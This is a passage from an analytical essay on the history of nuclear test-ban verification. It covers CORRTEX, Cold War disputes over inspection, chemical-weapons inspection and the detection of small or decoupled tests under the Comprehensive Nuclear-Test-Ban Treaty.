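The Reagan administration was not persuaded. In June 1988, William Burns, the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, told a House committee that the evidence for likely violations had become stronger. Asked to explain, he said that the United States aimed to verify Soviet compliance beyond reasonable doubt but could not yet do so, and that this was why the administration called violations likely. But an inability to verify compliance isn't evidence of a violation. In its 1990 report, the Bush administration said only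 that "past evidence suggested" some tests had been too large.

### CORRTEX

Reagan's solution was to renegotiate the verification rules around CORRTEX, an on-site method of measuring yield. Technicians drill a hole about ten meters from the one that holds the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. The explosion's shock wave crushes and shortens the cable. Instruments on the surface record how fast the cable shortens, which gives the speed of the shock wave. Analysts calculate the yield from that speed and the properties of the rock.

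The administration expected CORRTEX to be accurate to within a factor of 1.3 for tests above 50 kilotons in familiar kinds of rock. CORRTEX infers the yield from the movement of the ground, as seismology does, although officials called it a direct measurement. Van der Vink and Paine write that for a test near 150 kilotons, a one-meter error in the measured distance between the bomb and the cable changes the estimated yield by about 50 kilotons.

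Donald Ofte, a senior Energy Department official, explained why the administration wanted CORRTEX at a Heritage Foundation panel in January 1987, published as *Why the U.S. Must Test Nuclear Weapons* (Hackett 1987). He said that when Nixon's officials accepted the factor of two, most Soviet warheads had yields in the megatons, so Soviet designers would have learned little that mattered from tests at two or three times the limit. The Soviets had since put more, smaller warheads on each missile, with yields of around 500 kilotons. Tests at 300 kilotons would now be useful to them, he argued, so the United States needed better measurements.

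That is a real reason to raise the standard, because what counts as a significant violation can change as weapons do. But the case for it was weaker than it sounded. Livermore's director testified the following month that the United States had certified the yields of its newest warheads using tests from before the limit took effect, and that it normally assumed the Soviets had done the same. The Office of Technology Assessment also noted that many people thought the administration had chosen 1.3 simply because CORRTEX could achieve it.

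The study concluded that well-calibrated seismology would be about as accurate as CORRTEX. The United States could use CORRTEX to calibrate the Soviet site and then stop sending technicians to every large test. Administration witnesses told a House committee that the study was flawed. The committee asked for evidence but received none, as its chairman complained in a foreword to the published hearing. Van der Vink and Paine recount this with some feeling, and van der Vink had directed the study, so their account is not independent. The study's advisory panel included scientists from the three nuclear weapons laboratories, Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia, but its members did not necessarily endorse the report.

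### The joint experiment of 1988

In 1988, the two governments tried out their methods at each other's test sites. Several dozen Soviet scientists went to Nevada to watch CORRTEX measure an American explosion. The *Washington Post* reported that CORRTEX gave a yield of 155 to 163 kilotons, over the treaty's limit of 150. The State Department announced that the test had been "in conformity" with the treaty, and the chief American negotiator, Paul Robinson, said the yield was clearly below 150 kilotons.

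The Soviet news agency TASS reported that CORRTEX had indicated an American violation, while distant Soviet seismic stations, which American specialists considered unreliable, had correctly measured the planned yield of 140 kilotons.

The result doesn't discredit CORRTEX. If the true yield was 140 kilotons, a reading of 163 was about 16 percent too high, well within the claimed 30 percent. But the Americans were now in the position the Soviets had been in for a decade, with a reading slightly over the limit for a test they knew was legal. They attributed the reading to ordinary measurement error, which probably also explains the high readings for Soviet tests.

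Some further support for seismology came in 1989, when a Soviet journal published the yields of many past explosions. A seismic station in Norway had recorded Lg waves from four of the more recent ones, and all four measurements agreed with the published yields to within a factor of 1.3. This evidence is limited because it covers only four explosions and relies on the Soviets' own figures.

### Gaffney's statement

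However accurate CORRTEX is, it can't detect a secret test, because technicians have to set it up beside an announced one. It would be useless under a complete test ban, where any test would be secret and probably small.

Frank Gaffney had been the deputy assistant secretary of defense responsible for nuclear forces. In September 1988, soon after he left the Pentagon, he wrote in *Defense News* that "the inherent limitations of CORRTEX are regarded as virtues" by people in the government who wanted to slow the movement toward further limits on testing or a complete ban. They reasoned, he said, that the more time negotiators spent on monitoring methods irrelevant to a complete ban, "the easier it will be to stave off demands" for one. *Scientific American* reported that White House officials had privately told it much the same thing.

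Officials rarely write so openly about using verification as a delaying tactic, and Gaffney had no reason to embarrass these people, because he opposed a test ban himself. But he didn't name them, say how many there were, or say that their doubts about seismology were false. An official could sincerely want a better measurement of Soviet yields and also be glad that getting it would take years.

Other evidence fits his account. The administration said it lacked data from inside the Soviet Union, but in 1987 the White House rejected a proposal from members of Congress for 12 American seismic stations there. The United States had also backed out of its 1979 offer to supply a station at Obninsk.

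However, the administration was open about opposing a complete ban. According to the National Academies' *Nuclear Test Bans*, it kept a ban as a long-term goal but considered one contrary to American security at the time. At the Heritage panel in 1987, Gaffney, who was still in office, argued that the United States had to keep testing as long as it relied on nuclear weapons, and he didn't mention verification. Another speaker, Manfred Hamm of Georgetown University, said that past administrations had justified refusing a ban largely by saying it was unverifiable or would make the weapons less reliable. He thought these reasons no longer convinced the public, and that opponents should argue directly that a ban was bad for American security.

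### Ninety-eight to nothing

Presidents Bush and Gorbachev signed new verification rules on June 1, 1990. The rules allowed on-site inspection of tests above 35 kilotons. For tests above 50 kilotons, they also allowed measurement by CORRTEX or by seismic stations inside the host country.

That September, Boren (1990), the Oklahoma Democrat who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, presented the committee's findings to the Senate. The committee ruled out major Soviet violations of the limit, so the later Kazakhstan tests had not been at 300 kilotons. It could not say whether the Soviets had complied fully or had committed "a few slight violations", and it doubted that slight ones would have had much military purpose. But it found that the government's inability to settle the question had been "sufficient reason" to negotiate stricter rules. Under the new rules, the Soviets might still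 exceed the limit slightly without the United States being certain, but exceeding it by much would take a long, expensive and risky secret effort.

The administration's doubts were therefore exaggerated but not baseless. It was wrong to treat 300-kiloton tests as easy for the Soviets to hide, and it had little basis for calling violations likely. But it was correct that American seismologists, measuring distant explosions at a site they had never calibrated, could not tell whether the Soviets had slightly exceeded the limit.

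The Senate approved the treaty 98–0 on September 25, according to The Reagan Vision's *Threshold Test Ban Treaty (TTBT)*. Voteview's *101st Congress > Senate > Vote 562* records the same result for the companion treaty on peaceful explosions. The Heritage Foundation's *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty and U.S. Nuclear Disarmament* attributes the long delay to verification concerns that only the new rules resolved.

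The vote supports that account for this treaty. The administration had asked for an attainable standard, on-site measurement. Once the Soviets accepted it, the administration supported the treaty, as did every senator who voted.

But we can infer much less from the vote about a complete test ban, which van der Vink and Paine believe was the real target of the delay. By 1990, opponents of a ban gave up very little by accepting the 150-kiloton limit, since the United States had been observing it for 14 years and had carried out about 220 tests in that time. When the Bush administration sent the treaty to the Senate, it said that the new rules would have to operate for a period, which it did not define, before it could consider any further limits. In September 1992, without waiting for the administration, Congress suspended American tests for nine months and ordered them to end after 1996 unless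 another country was still testing.

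## What happened when the other side accepted inspection?

Someone who really wants inspection should welcome the other side's agreement to it. The first Bush administration did so in 1990, when it backed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty after the Soviets had accepted on-site measurement. In other cases, American officials responded to Soviet concessions by leaving the talks or asking for less inspection than before.

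### Proposals made to be refused

A government risks little by making a proposal that the other side is sure to reject. Krass wrote in his book for SIPRI that both superpowers often did this, and that one historian had called it "onus-shifting".

The Soviet Union used this tactic when it called for "general and complete disarmament", a principle it favored in the 1950s and that Krass considered a guaranteed non-starter. Soviet negotiators wanted to agree on the goal first and on control measures afterwards. Their ambassador, Semyon Tsarapkin, compared the American approach to arguing about which mothballs would best preserve a bearskin while the bear was still in the woods. Krass answered that there is little point in shooting the bear if nobody can preserve the skin.

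In 1961, the American and Soviet governments signed a joint statement of principles for disarmament. John McCloy, an adviser to President Kennedy, then told the Soviets that American support depended on verifying the weapons each side kept as well as those it gave up. Valerian Zorin, the deputy foreign minister, replied that his government was "resolutely opposed to the establishment of control over armaments". Under Zorin's terms, inspectors could have watched the Soviets destroy 100 missiles without learning how many they had left.

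President Eisenhower's Open Skies plan of July 1955 would have let each country's aircraft photograph all of the other's territory, and the two governments would have exchanged complete blueprints of their military establishments. Documents from the period show that American leaders did fear a surprise attack, which overflights might have revealed in advance, although many people believe Eisenhower knew the Soviets would refuse. The documents also show that Moscow had good reason to refuse. The United States already had the weapons to attack Soviet nuclear forces and mainly lacked accurate information about where those forces were.

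The Soviets became more tolerant of American reconnaissance satellites once they could take satellite photographs themselves. According to SIPRI's *Technology and politics*, they quietly dropped their objection in 1963, most likely because they realized that satellites would be just as useful to them.

The evidence of motive is more direct for Richard Nixon. Gerard Smith, his chief negotiator in the first SALT talks, wrote that Nixon had told the delegation to "raise the flag of on-site inspection" if the Soviets proposed banning missiles with several independently aimed warheads. Smith thought Nixon "must have known" that Moscow would almost certainly refuse. Nixon planned to ask for inspection only if the Soviets suggested a ban, which makes the demand look like a way to avoid one, even though it was reasonable to want a closer look at the warheads than a satellite could give. SALT II later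 limited these missiles without on-site inspection.

By one count, 20 of 22 American verification proposals and six of nine Soviet ones included intrusive monitoring. It isn't clear how many of those 20 American proposals the United States wanted the Soviet Union to accept. When a senator suggested that Americans might not want communists in their defense plants, William Colby, the former CIA director, agreed that Lockheed might not like "Soviet colonels walking through their secret skunk works".

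### The Soviet reversal of May 1955

Two months before Open Skies, the Soviets had moved a long way toward the Western position in a United Nations disarmament subcommittee. In March 1955, the United States, Britain, France and Canada had proposed prohibiting nuclear weapons and making major cuts in other forces. No stage would begin until an international control organ reported that it could enforce that stage. The Soviets first replied with their usual plan, in which inspection came after disarmament. On May 10, they proposed placing international control posts at large ports, railway junctions, main highways and airfields during the first stage. The posts would warn if a country was mobilizing for a surprise attack.

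James Wadsworth, the American delegate, welcomed this the next day and said the Soviet Union had "reversed its line", although its inspection terms still seemed to fall short of what safety required. A week later, the United States broke off the talks, saying the pause would be temporary, while the Soviets wanted to continue. Eisenhower announced Open Skies in July, and Washington later withdrew all its earlier positions on levels of disarmament. Krass thought this sent the whole question of disarmament and inspection "back to square one".

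Wadsworth's reservation was fair. Inspectors at ports and railway junctions could have seen an army on the move, but they would have had little chance of finding hidden nuclear bombs, which the plan was supposed to abolish. If the American government had wanted the treaty, it could have asked for more inspection. Instead it abandoned its own disarmament proposals, so no Soviet concession on inspection could have produced a treaty. American officials may have offered sweeping disarmament because they never expected to carry it out, and reconsidered when the Soviets took up the offer.

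### Twenty inspections, then seven, against three

Talks on a complete nuclear test ban opened in Geneva in 1958. Distant seismometers could not always distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of some unexplained tremors. The United States at first wanted the right to inspect any such tremor. Early in 1960, it proposed to limit the underground ban to tests above magnitude 4.75, with criteria that would have led to about 20 inspections a year, according to the National Academies. Kennedy's first draft treaty set the number at 12 to 20, depending on how many tremors were unidentified, while the Soviets would accept three.

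By 1962, the Soviets had withdrawn even their offer of two or three inspections and wanted each country to rely on its own instruments. Khrushchev renewed the offer after the Cuban missile crisis, reportedly because he mistakenly believed Kennedy would accept it. The Americans lowered their demand to eight and then seven, but never revealed their fallback position of six.

American negotiators said the number of inspections was a technical question, and the Soviets said it was political. The Soviets were mostly right, because seismologists could estimate how many tremors would go unexplained each year but couldn't say how much risk of missing a test a government should accept. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes both three and seven as political judgments about that risk.

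The Soviet diplomat Nikolai Fedorenko argued that the United States had shown its old inspection quota "had no foundation" by cutting it in half, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 16, among Foster, Fedorenko, and Tsarapkin*. That doesn't quite follow, because American monitoring had improved and better instruments leave fewer tremors to inspect.

The table shows inspectors' chance of exposing at least one nuclear test in a year under each quota. The example is invented and assumes that inspectors choose at random among the unexplained tremors and always recognize the site of a test when they visit it.

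| Inspections a year | 100 tremors, one a test | 100 tremors, five of them tests | 20 tremors, one a test | 20 tremors, five of them tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 3% | 14% | 15% | 60% |
| 7 | 7% | 31% | 35% | 92% |
| 20 | 20% | 68% | 100% | 100% |

Reducing the number of unexplained tremors from 100 to 20 improves the odds of detection more than raising the inspection quota from three to seven. Real inspectors would improve the odds by picking the most suspicious tremors, but they might also search the wrong place. A growing number of American experts thought three inspections a year would be enough to deter cheating, and these figures make that view defensible if the seismology was good.

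Some participants saw five inspections as the obvious compromise, but apparently neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev felt secure enough to propose it. The military, the weapons laboratories and influential members of Congress strongly opposed any further concession by Kennedy, and Khrushchev told Western visitors that he had used up his political credit at home by offering three.

Even if the two sides had settled on five inspections, they would still have had to agree on how an inspection would work. The Americans had elaborate procedures in mind, and the Soviets had shown no sign of allowing the access these required. They also disagreed about the number of "black boxes", automatic seismic stations that the Soviets had suggested placing on each country's territory. The Soviets would accept three, while the Americans wanted eight to ten.

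In July 1963, Khrushchev withdrew the offer of three inspections, saying the West would use them for espionage, and proposed banning tests everywhere except underground. Negotiators in Moscow finished the Limited Test Ban Treaty in ten days that month. It had no special verification provisions, because each country could detect tests in the air, in space and under water with its national technical means. The two governments avoided the argument about inspection by leaving out the tests that required it, so both could keep testing underground.

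The United States kept lowering its demand, so its conduct here doesn't look like a simple blocking tactic. Kennedy probably lowered the demand because he wanted a treaty, and he stopped at seven inspections partly because he had to satisfy domestic opponents.

### Obninsk

President Carter revived the talks on a complete ban on nuclear tests. In 1979, the United States offered to supply a seismic station at Obninsk, a town southwest of Moscow, but backed away after the Soviets accepted. The station would have provided data from inside the Soviet Union, which American officials later complained they lacked, though one station would not have settled whether a ban was verifiable.

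Under pressure from the Pentagon and the weapons laboratories, Carter shortened his proposed nuclear test ban from five years to three. According to Physics Today, the Soviets then asked why they should accept ten seismic stations for such a short treaty. They still agreed to ten in principle in early 1979, provided that Britain, the third party to the talks, also accepted ten. Britain is about a ninetieth of the size of the Soviet Union, so seismology can hardly have been the reason for that condition.

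The National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, attributes the stalemate in Carter's talks to Pentagon doubts about a ban and to the pressures of the Cold War. Either could explain the retreat over Obninsk, since officials who didn't want a ban had no reason to want a station to monitor one, and relations with Moscow were worsening.

### The missile inspections of 1987

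In mid-1986, the Soviets were still trying to put off verification in the talks on intermediate-range missiles, according to an official American history released by the CIA. Gorbachev accepted on-site inspection in principle when he met Reagan at Reykjavik that October.

The United States presented its detailed demands in March 1987. Inspectors could visit any suspect site at short notice, and the host country would have no right to refuse. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Unveils Plan to Verify Missile Cuts* reported that each country would also station about 200 people at six to 14 of the other's missile facilities. The Soviets could in principle have demanded to see CIA headquarters, but an administration official expected them not to, because the Americans would then ask to see the KGB's. Few American officials thought Moscow would accept the whole package.

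According to the National Security Archive (2019), Moscow surprised the Americans by accepting the principle of inspection at any time and place. In April, Gorbachev offered Secretary of State George Shultz a more thorough inspection system than the United States was ready for.

In August, the United States cut back its own plan, dropping the permanent inspectors at missile plants and sharply limiting inspections of suspect sites. State Department spokeswoman Phyllis Oakley said in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Trims Verification Plan for Missile Treaty* that circumstances had changed. The March plan had let each country keep 100 warheads outside Europe, but in July Gorbachev had agreed to eliminate the missiles worldwide. She argued that this made verification easier because the missile factories would have to close.

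This was a real change, but other officials said it was the secondary reason. The main reason, they said in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. to Seek Limits for On-Site Arms Verification, Officials Say*, was that American intelligence agencies and European allies opposed having Soviet inspectors at sensitive Western sites. The CIA, FBI, National Security Agency and Energy Department all wanted some places off limits, and Britain and West Germany objected to inspections near their own bases.

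Oakley was also wrong about the most important factory. The Soviet plant at Votkinsk had assembled the banned SS-20, but it stayed open because it also made the SS-25, a permitted long-range missile. The SS-25 was big enough to hide an SS-20's first stage, so the final treaty brought back permanent inspectors, who watched missiles leave the plant but could not enter the production areas. Smithson's *Still Rudderless* describes the large machine the Americans installed there to X-ray railcar canisters.

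According to Time, some hard-liners had seen the original demand as a way to get the Soviets to reject a treaty. The magazine named none of them, so this is weaker evidence than a document would be. It also quoted Jack Mendelsohn of the Arms Control Association, an advocacy group, who offered a less sinister explanation: "Nobody thought seriously about what the impact on us would be". He told the Los Angeles Times (1987) that the reduced plan was still adequate to prevent any militarily significant cheating.

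The treaty Reagan signed that December let inspectors return to former missile sites at short notice, but not go anywhere they liked. A missile could still be hidden somewhere else, as Nitze conceded. According to the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence*, only "anytime, anywhere inspections without a possibility of refusal" could have given more assurance. The United States had itself proposed such inspections.

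### "Open invitation"

Vice President George Bush had presented a similar plan for chemical weapons three years earlier. On April 18, 1984, he gave the Geneva disarmament conference a draft treaty banning them completely. In his speech, recorded in the Conference on Disarmament's *Final Record of the Two Hundred and Sixtieth Plenary Meeting* (1984), he explained that chemical weapons look almost exactly like ordinary munitions and that the plants that make them look like other chemical plants. Inspectors could watch a country destroy its declared stocks, but the hard problem was finding undeclared ones.

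Bush answered with an "open invitation" proposal, which would require every member to open all its military and government-owned or government-controlled facilities to international inspectors on short notice. He acknowledged that this would burden every country and said the United States was willing to accept that.

Viktor Issraelyan, the Soviet delegate, called the verification terms "deliberately unacceptable", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief*. He said the proposal was meant to conceal preparations for a $10 billion American program of chemical rearmament. The Soviet news agency Tass objected more specifically that every Soviet chemical works would be open to inspection because the state owned them all, while most American ones would not be because they were privately owned, according to The Press' *U.S. plan magnifies checks* (1984).

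Reagan's secret directive approving the plan, the White House's *U.S. Initiative to Ban Chemical Weapons* (1984), partly supports both sides. He ordered officials to develop security measures for sensitive American sites that foreign inspectors might ask to visit, which would have been unnecessary if he was certain Moscow would refuse. But he also ordered a strategy to keep the chemical weapons program going until an effective ban was in place. A government can prepare for failed talks without wanting them to fail, and the directive doesn't mention any hope of a refusal.

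In August 1987, the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, accepted mandatory inspections of suspected chemical weapons sites. The Christian Science Monitor's *ARMS CONTROL. New Soviet proposals on chemical weapons and arms in space* noted that Soviet refusal to accept such inspections had been one of the main obstacles to a ban. Four years later, the United States asked to exclude inspectors from some sites and limit their access at others. Officials feared that countries would use the treaty to visit places such as plants developing stealth aircraft, according to the Deseret News' *U.S. eases treaty demand for open and immediate chemical arms inspections*.

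The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, settled on *managed access*. A member can demand an inspection of any site in another member's territory. But under the convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, the host can remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, switch off computers and restrict what inspectors' chemical samples are tested for. It can also limit inspectors to a certain number of buildings, which they choose. A host that gives less than full access must make every reasonable effort to address the suspicion that prompted the inspection another way.

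This is much weaker than what Bush proposed, but a host that hides too much will look guilty. According to the Arms Control Association, no country had asked for one of these inspections by 2004, so nobody knew how well it would work.

Routine inspections have taken place, and Smithson found that the United States hosted them grudgingly. During one early visit, American officials refused to lend the inspectors an electrical adapter or let them buy one, because it was not approved equipment. When inspectors wanted to tag enough shells to check the American stockpile, officials pressed them to tag very few and expected them to trust the colored markings on the rest. At Soviet missile sites, the Americans had refused to rely on exterior markings and insisted on measuring the missiles.

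### Secrets at home

In August 1987, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger warned that the Soviets might use inspections to acquire American technology. Soviet officials had been making the same complaint about American inspection plans since the 1940s. Weinberger's concern was legitimate, which suggests that the Soviet complaint had often been legitimate too.

The risk was also foreseeable. Colby had joked about Soviet colonels at Lockheed, Reagan's own directive had raised the problem in 1984, and the allies had objected before the March 1987 plan went to Geneva. American officials had therefore demanded more than their own agencies would tolerate, and the Soviet refusal had spared them from resolving the conflict. A government can get into that position through poor planning, without anyone meaning to block a treaty.

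After the Soviet concessions, the United States reduced its demands in 1987 and 1991 and then signed the treaties. An official who wanted to prevent agreement would have demanded more or abandoned the proposal, as Washington did in 1955. The Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, a critical account, says that giving up "any time, anywhere" inspection helped put the chemical weapons negotiations "on the fast track".

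The hard-liners who hoped for a Soviet refusal in 1987 were disappointed, because Gorbachev said yes and Reagan wanted a treaty before he left office. Other conservatives objected to the retreat to weaker inspection. James Hackett of the Heritage Foundation complained to Time that the new arrangements "do not guarantee that the Soviets won't cheat". He was consistent in opposing weaker inspection after Moscow had accepted the principle, but the March plan couldn't have guaranteed Soviet compliance either.

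## Could low-yield and decoupled nuclear tests be detected, and would they matter?

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, provides for seismic stations on members' territory and inspections of suspicious events, both of which Kennedy and Khrushchev had failed to agree on. But it gives monitors a harder job than any earlier test treaty did. Seismologists had to tell a 150-kiloton explosion from a 300-kiloton one under the 1974 treaty, but the complete ban requires them to tell a very small nuclear explosion from a mine blast or a minor earthquake.

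### A ban with no lower limit

The treaty forbids "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion", however small. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, President Clinton first considered a temporary treaty that would allow low-yield tests. In 1995, he settled on a permanent zero-yield ban.

The American government takes "zero yield" to mean that the treaty allows subcritical experiments and bans supercritical ones, even those that release almost no energy. In these experiments, conventional explosives squeeze a piece of plutonium, and some of its atoms split and release neutrons that split others. The experiment is subcritical if each round of splitting is smaller than the last, so that the reaction dies out, and supercritical if each round is larger. According to *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), a paper from the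 German research institute SWP, the United States has carried out 34 subcritical experiments since 1992. Each releases nuclear energy equivalent to about a tenth of a milligram of TNT.

Some governments may not accept this line. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, writes that the negotiating states all understood the ban to cover any supercritical chain reaction. Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, write that the negotiators chose to leave the line undefined. The treaty's text doesn't define it, so Liang's version depends on what governments have said elsewhere. In 2019, the head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency said that Russia and China had weakened a joint statement that would have affirmed a common understanding of zero yield.

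No outside sensor can verify zero yield completely. The conventional explosives in a nuclear weapons experiment release far more energy than the smallest forbidden chain reaction, so a legal experiment and an illegal one can shake the ground by the same amount. If the experiment takes place in a strong steel vessel, it may release no radioactive gas either. Wind, waves and traffic also shake the ground constantly, so signals below some size are lost in the noise. Better instruments can lower that limit, but not to zero.

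In its compliance reports, the United States has accused Russia of crossing this line by carrying out supercritical tests. It repeated the charge in the April 2025 edition, according to TWZ. Russia denies it. The public cannot judge the charge because Washington has not released the intelligence behind it, and tests this small would leave little for anyone else to record.

A senator who demands proof that nobody has broken the ban is therefore asking for something unattainable. But, as with SALT II's 5 percent rule, the limit came from the governments that wrote the treaty, not from the senator. SWP explains that they left out a minimum yield to avoid creating loopholes.

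Rodgers and Bermudez suggest that if Washington insists on testing, the nuclear powers could fall back on openly allowing monitored tests below about 500 tons. Monitors could enforce that limit more easily than a zero-yield limit. But governments would argue about whether a given test was 400 tons or 600, much as they once argued about the 150-kiloton limit, and the change would also legalize some militarily useful tests.

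### Stations and inspectors

The treaty provides for 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories. More than half of the stations are seismic. The others monitor underwater sound, very low-frequency sound in the atmosphere, or radioactive particles and gases in the air. Only radioactivity can show that a suspicious explosion was nuclear. In February 2026, the treaty's organization, the CTBTO (2026), counted 307 of the 337 facilities as certified and operating.

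Some seismic stations are arrays of many instruments spread over several kilometers. A wave from a distant event reaches the instruments in a predictable order, while the background noise differs between them. Adding the recordings together therefore strengthens the signal relative to the noise, and the improvement grows with the square root of the number of instruments. In principle, an array of 16 can detect a signal four times weaker than a single instrument can, although in practice the gain is smaller.

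Inspectors would follow up on events that the station data left unexplained. A member country could request an inspection, and at least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's executive council would have to approve it. The inspectors could search an area of up to 1,000 square kilometers and no more than 50 kilometers across.

None of this can happen until the treaty enters into force, which requires ratification by 44 named countries. Nine of those ratifications are still missing. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, China has not ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The stations operate provisionally in the meantime.

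### Muffling an explosion

In 1959, during the Geneva test-ban talks, the RAND physicist Albert Latter worked out that a country might hide an underground test by setting it off in a large cavity, a technique called *decoupling*. An explosion packed tightly in rock crushes the rock around it and sends out strong seismic waves. In a big enough cavity, most of the energy goes into raising the pressure of the gas inside. The gas pushes on the walls gently enough for the rock to spring back, so the waves are much weaker.

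The idea came from weapons scientists who opposed a test ban. It was correct, and it gave opponents of the ban a strong argument. The United States tested it in 1966 with a nuclear explosion of about 400 tons in a salt dome in Mississippi. According to Liang, the greatest reduction on record, also in a salt dome, made an explosion look 70 times smaller than it was.

A formula that seismologists often use for hard rock in geologically stable regions shows what this does to the signal:

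magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

An ordinary 1-kiloton explosion has a seismic magnitude of 4.45. Decoupling that makes it look 70 times smaller lowers the magnitude by 0.75 × log₁₀(70), or about 1.4, to roughly 3.1, and makes the seismic waves about 24 times weaker. The explosion then looks like an ordinary 14-ton blast, and mines around the world set off blasts of that size.

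A cavity in rock muffles an explosion less than one in salt. Liang reports that the National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012), a study for the US government, put the reduction in rock at a factor of 20 to 40. That would give the same 1-kiloton explosion a magnitude of 3.2 to 3.5.

A country that wants to hide a nuclear test has to hide more than the seismic waves. The National Academy of Sciences' *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2002) points out that it has to keep every kind of signal low enough to escape detection. Satellites may photograph the digging, radioactive gas may leak through cracks, and someone may talk.

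The evader also can't be sure how big the explosion will be. Rodgers and Bermudez give two American examples. The Castle Bravo test of 1954 yielded 15 megatons when its designers expected 6. In 1957, a safety test that was supposed to have almost no nuclear yield exploded with the force of 500 tons of TNT. A mistake like that could expose a secret test. The National Research Council thought that uncertainty about the decoupling itself would be another difficult technical problem.

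### How small an explosion can monitors identify?

When the Senate voted in 1999, most of the network did not exist yet, so people usually quoted its design goal of identifying unmuffled explosions of about 1 kiloton anywhere in the world.

Three years later, the National Academy of Sciences published a study by a panel that included three former directors of the nuclear weapons laboratories. The study confirmed a detection threshold of 1 kiloton in all environments but found that monitors could detect much smaller explosions in many places. The Academy's 2012 study largely reaffirmed these conclusions. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Summary of the National Academy of Sciences 2012 Report* (2012) quotes the 2012 study's statement that the United States could monitor secret testing better "than at any time in the past".

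| Who gave the limit | Where it applies | Smallest ordinary explosion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Design goal, as of 1999 | Worldwide | About 1 kiloton |
| National Academy of Sciences, 2002 | Worldwide | 1 kiloton |
| National Academy of Sciences, 2002 | Hard rock in many regions | About 100 tons |
| National Academy of Sciences, 2002 | Russia's Arctic test site | 10 tons or less |
| National Research Council, 2012 | As in 2002 | Broadly unchanged |
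| Analysts at the Livermore laboratory, 2020 | Known test sites | A few tons or less |
| CTBTO, 2026 | Worldwide | About 500 tons |

The Livermore figure is for noticing an event by matching its waves to recordings of earlier tests at the same site, while the CTBTO's is for the harder task of recognizing that an event looks like a nuclear test. In *Statement from Dr. Robert Floyd* (2026), the CTBTO's head told diplomats that its network records extremely small events but can't confidently determine the origin of every one. American intelligence agencies also have their own sensors, which are probably better in places they care about.

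Multiplying the detection limit by the reduction from decoupling gives an estimate of the largest test that could escape detection. At a closely watched site with a limit of 10 tons, a 20- to 40-fold reduction would hide a test of 200 to 400 tons. The estimate isn't believable for the worldwide limit of 500 tons, where it gives 10 to 20 kilotons. The 70-fold reduction comes from small tests, and a much bigger explosion needs a much bigger cavity, which is harder to dig and hide.

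North Korea's nuclear tests have been the best real trial of the network. In October 2006, North Korea exploded a device of less than a kiloton. Although the network was little more than half built, over 20 of its seismic stations recorded the explosion, and two weeks later a station in northern Canada detected radioactive xenon that matched it. The network also recorded all five later tests, which were larger. This is good evidence that a country can't hide an ordinary test of several hundred tons. It is weaker evidence about decoupled tests, because North Korea announced its explosions and wanted the world to notice them. After the 2009 test, no station found any radioactive gas, so even a test that everyone knows about may not produce direct proof that it was nuclear.

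### What a country could learn from tests this small

The Congressional Research Service summarized the disagreement in 2008. Supporters of the treaty applied Harold Brown's "double bind" to tests, arguing that any test that escaped detection would be too small to matter. Opponents said secret tests by other countries could put the United States at a serious disadvantage. How well the supporters' argument holds depends on who is testing.

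According to Liang, the National Research Council found that tests under 100 tons could help a country check the safety of its warheads and develop simple low-yield ones. Tests between 100 tons and 1 kiloton could help it improve its designs and confirm that some untested ones worked. Barely supercritical tests would be much less useful, helping mainly with safety and with checking computer models.

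A country building its first weapon would struggle to use such tests secretly. It mainly needs to know that its design works at full yield, which usually means an explosion of several kilotons or more. It also has no earlier tests to help it predict the yield of a smaller device. North Korea reportedly told China to expect about 4 kilotons in 2006, but the explosion yielded less than one. A similar error in the other direction would have exposed a test meant to be secret.

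An experienced nuclear power can predict its yields better than a new one, but it usually has less to learn from testing. The United States conducted 1,054 tests and the Soviet Union 715, and the Americans have spent decades building computer simulations from their results. The 2012 study concluded that the United States could maintain its arsenal without testing for the foreseeable future.

The double bind is weaker for China than for a beginner or for the United States. China has tested 45 times, so it knows enough to predict the yield of a small device, but because its instruments were poorer than the Americans', it still has a lot to gain from exploding one. SWP suggests that tests of a few hundred tons could help it develop low-yield warheads for a war over Taiwan, or smaller warheads in general.

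Even so, this would be a limited gain. American planners worry most about the size of China's arsenal, which has doubled in recent years to about 600 warheads. Even a perfectly verified test ban would not have stopped that growth, because China can build more warheads of the designs it tested before 1996.

Christopher Ford, a senior arms control official in the first Trump administration, thinks even extremely small tests matter. In *US Claims of Secret Nuclear Testing & Implications* (Ford 2026), he argues that Russia and China have been learning from them while the United States has denied itself the same knowledge. He wants the United States to carry out similar tests. SWP and the CSIS analysts Rodgers and Bermudez, however, conclude that if everyone resumed full-scale testing, America's rivals would gain more because they have more to learn. Ford isn't proposing full-scale tests, so the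 two positions conflict less than they seem to. But a rule that allowed the United States to carry out small tests would presumably allow China to do the same.

### The alleged test of June 22, 2020

On February 6, 2026, Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's under secretary for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had secretly tested nuclear weapons. He gave one date, June 22, 2020, and said China had used decoupling to hide its activities and had been preparing tests "with designated yields in the hundreds of tons" (DiNanno 2026, *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*). He didn't say how large the 2020 explosion was.

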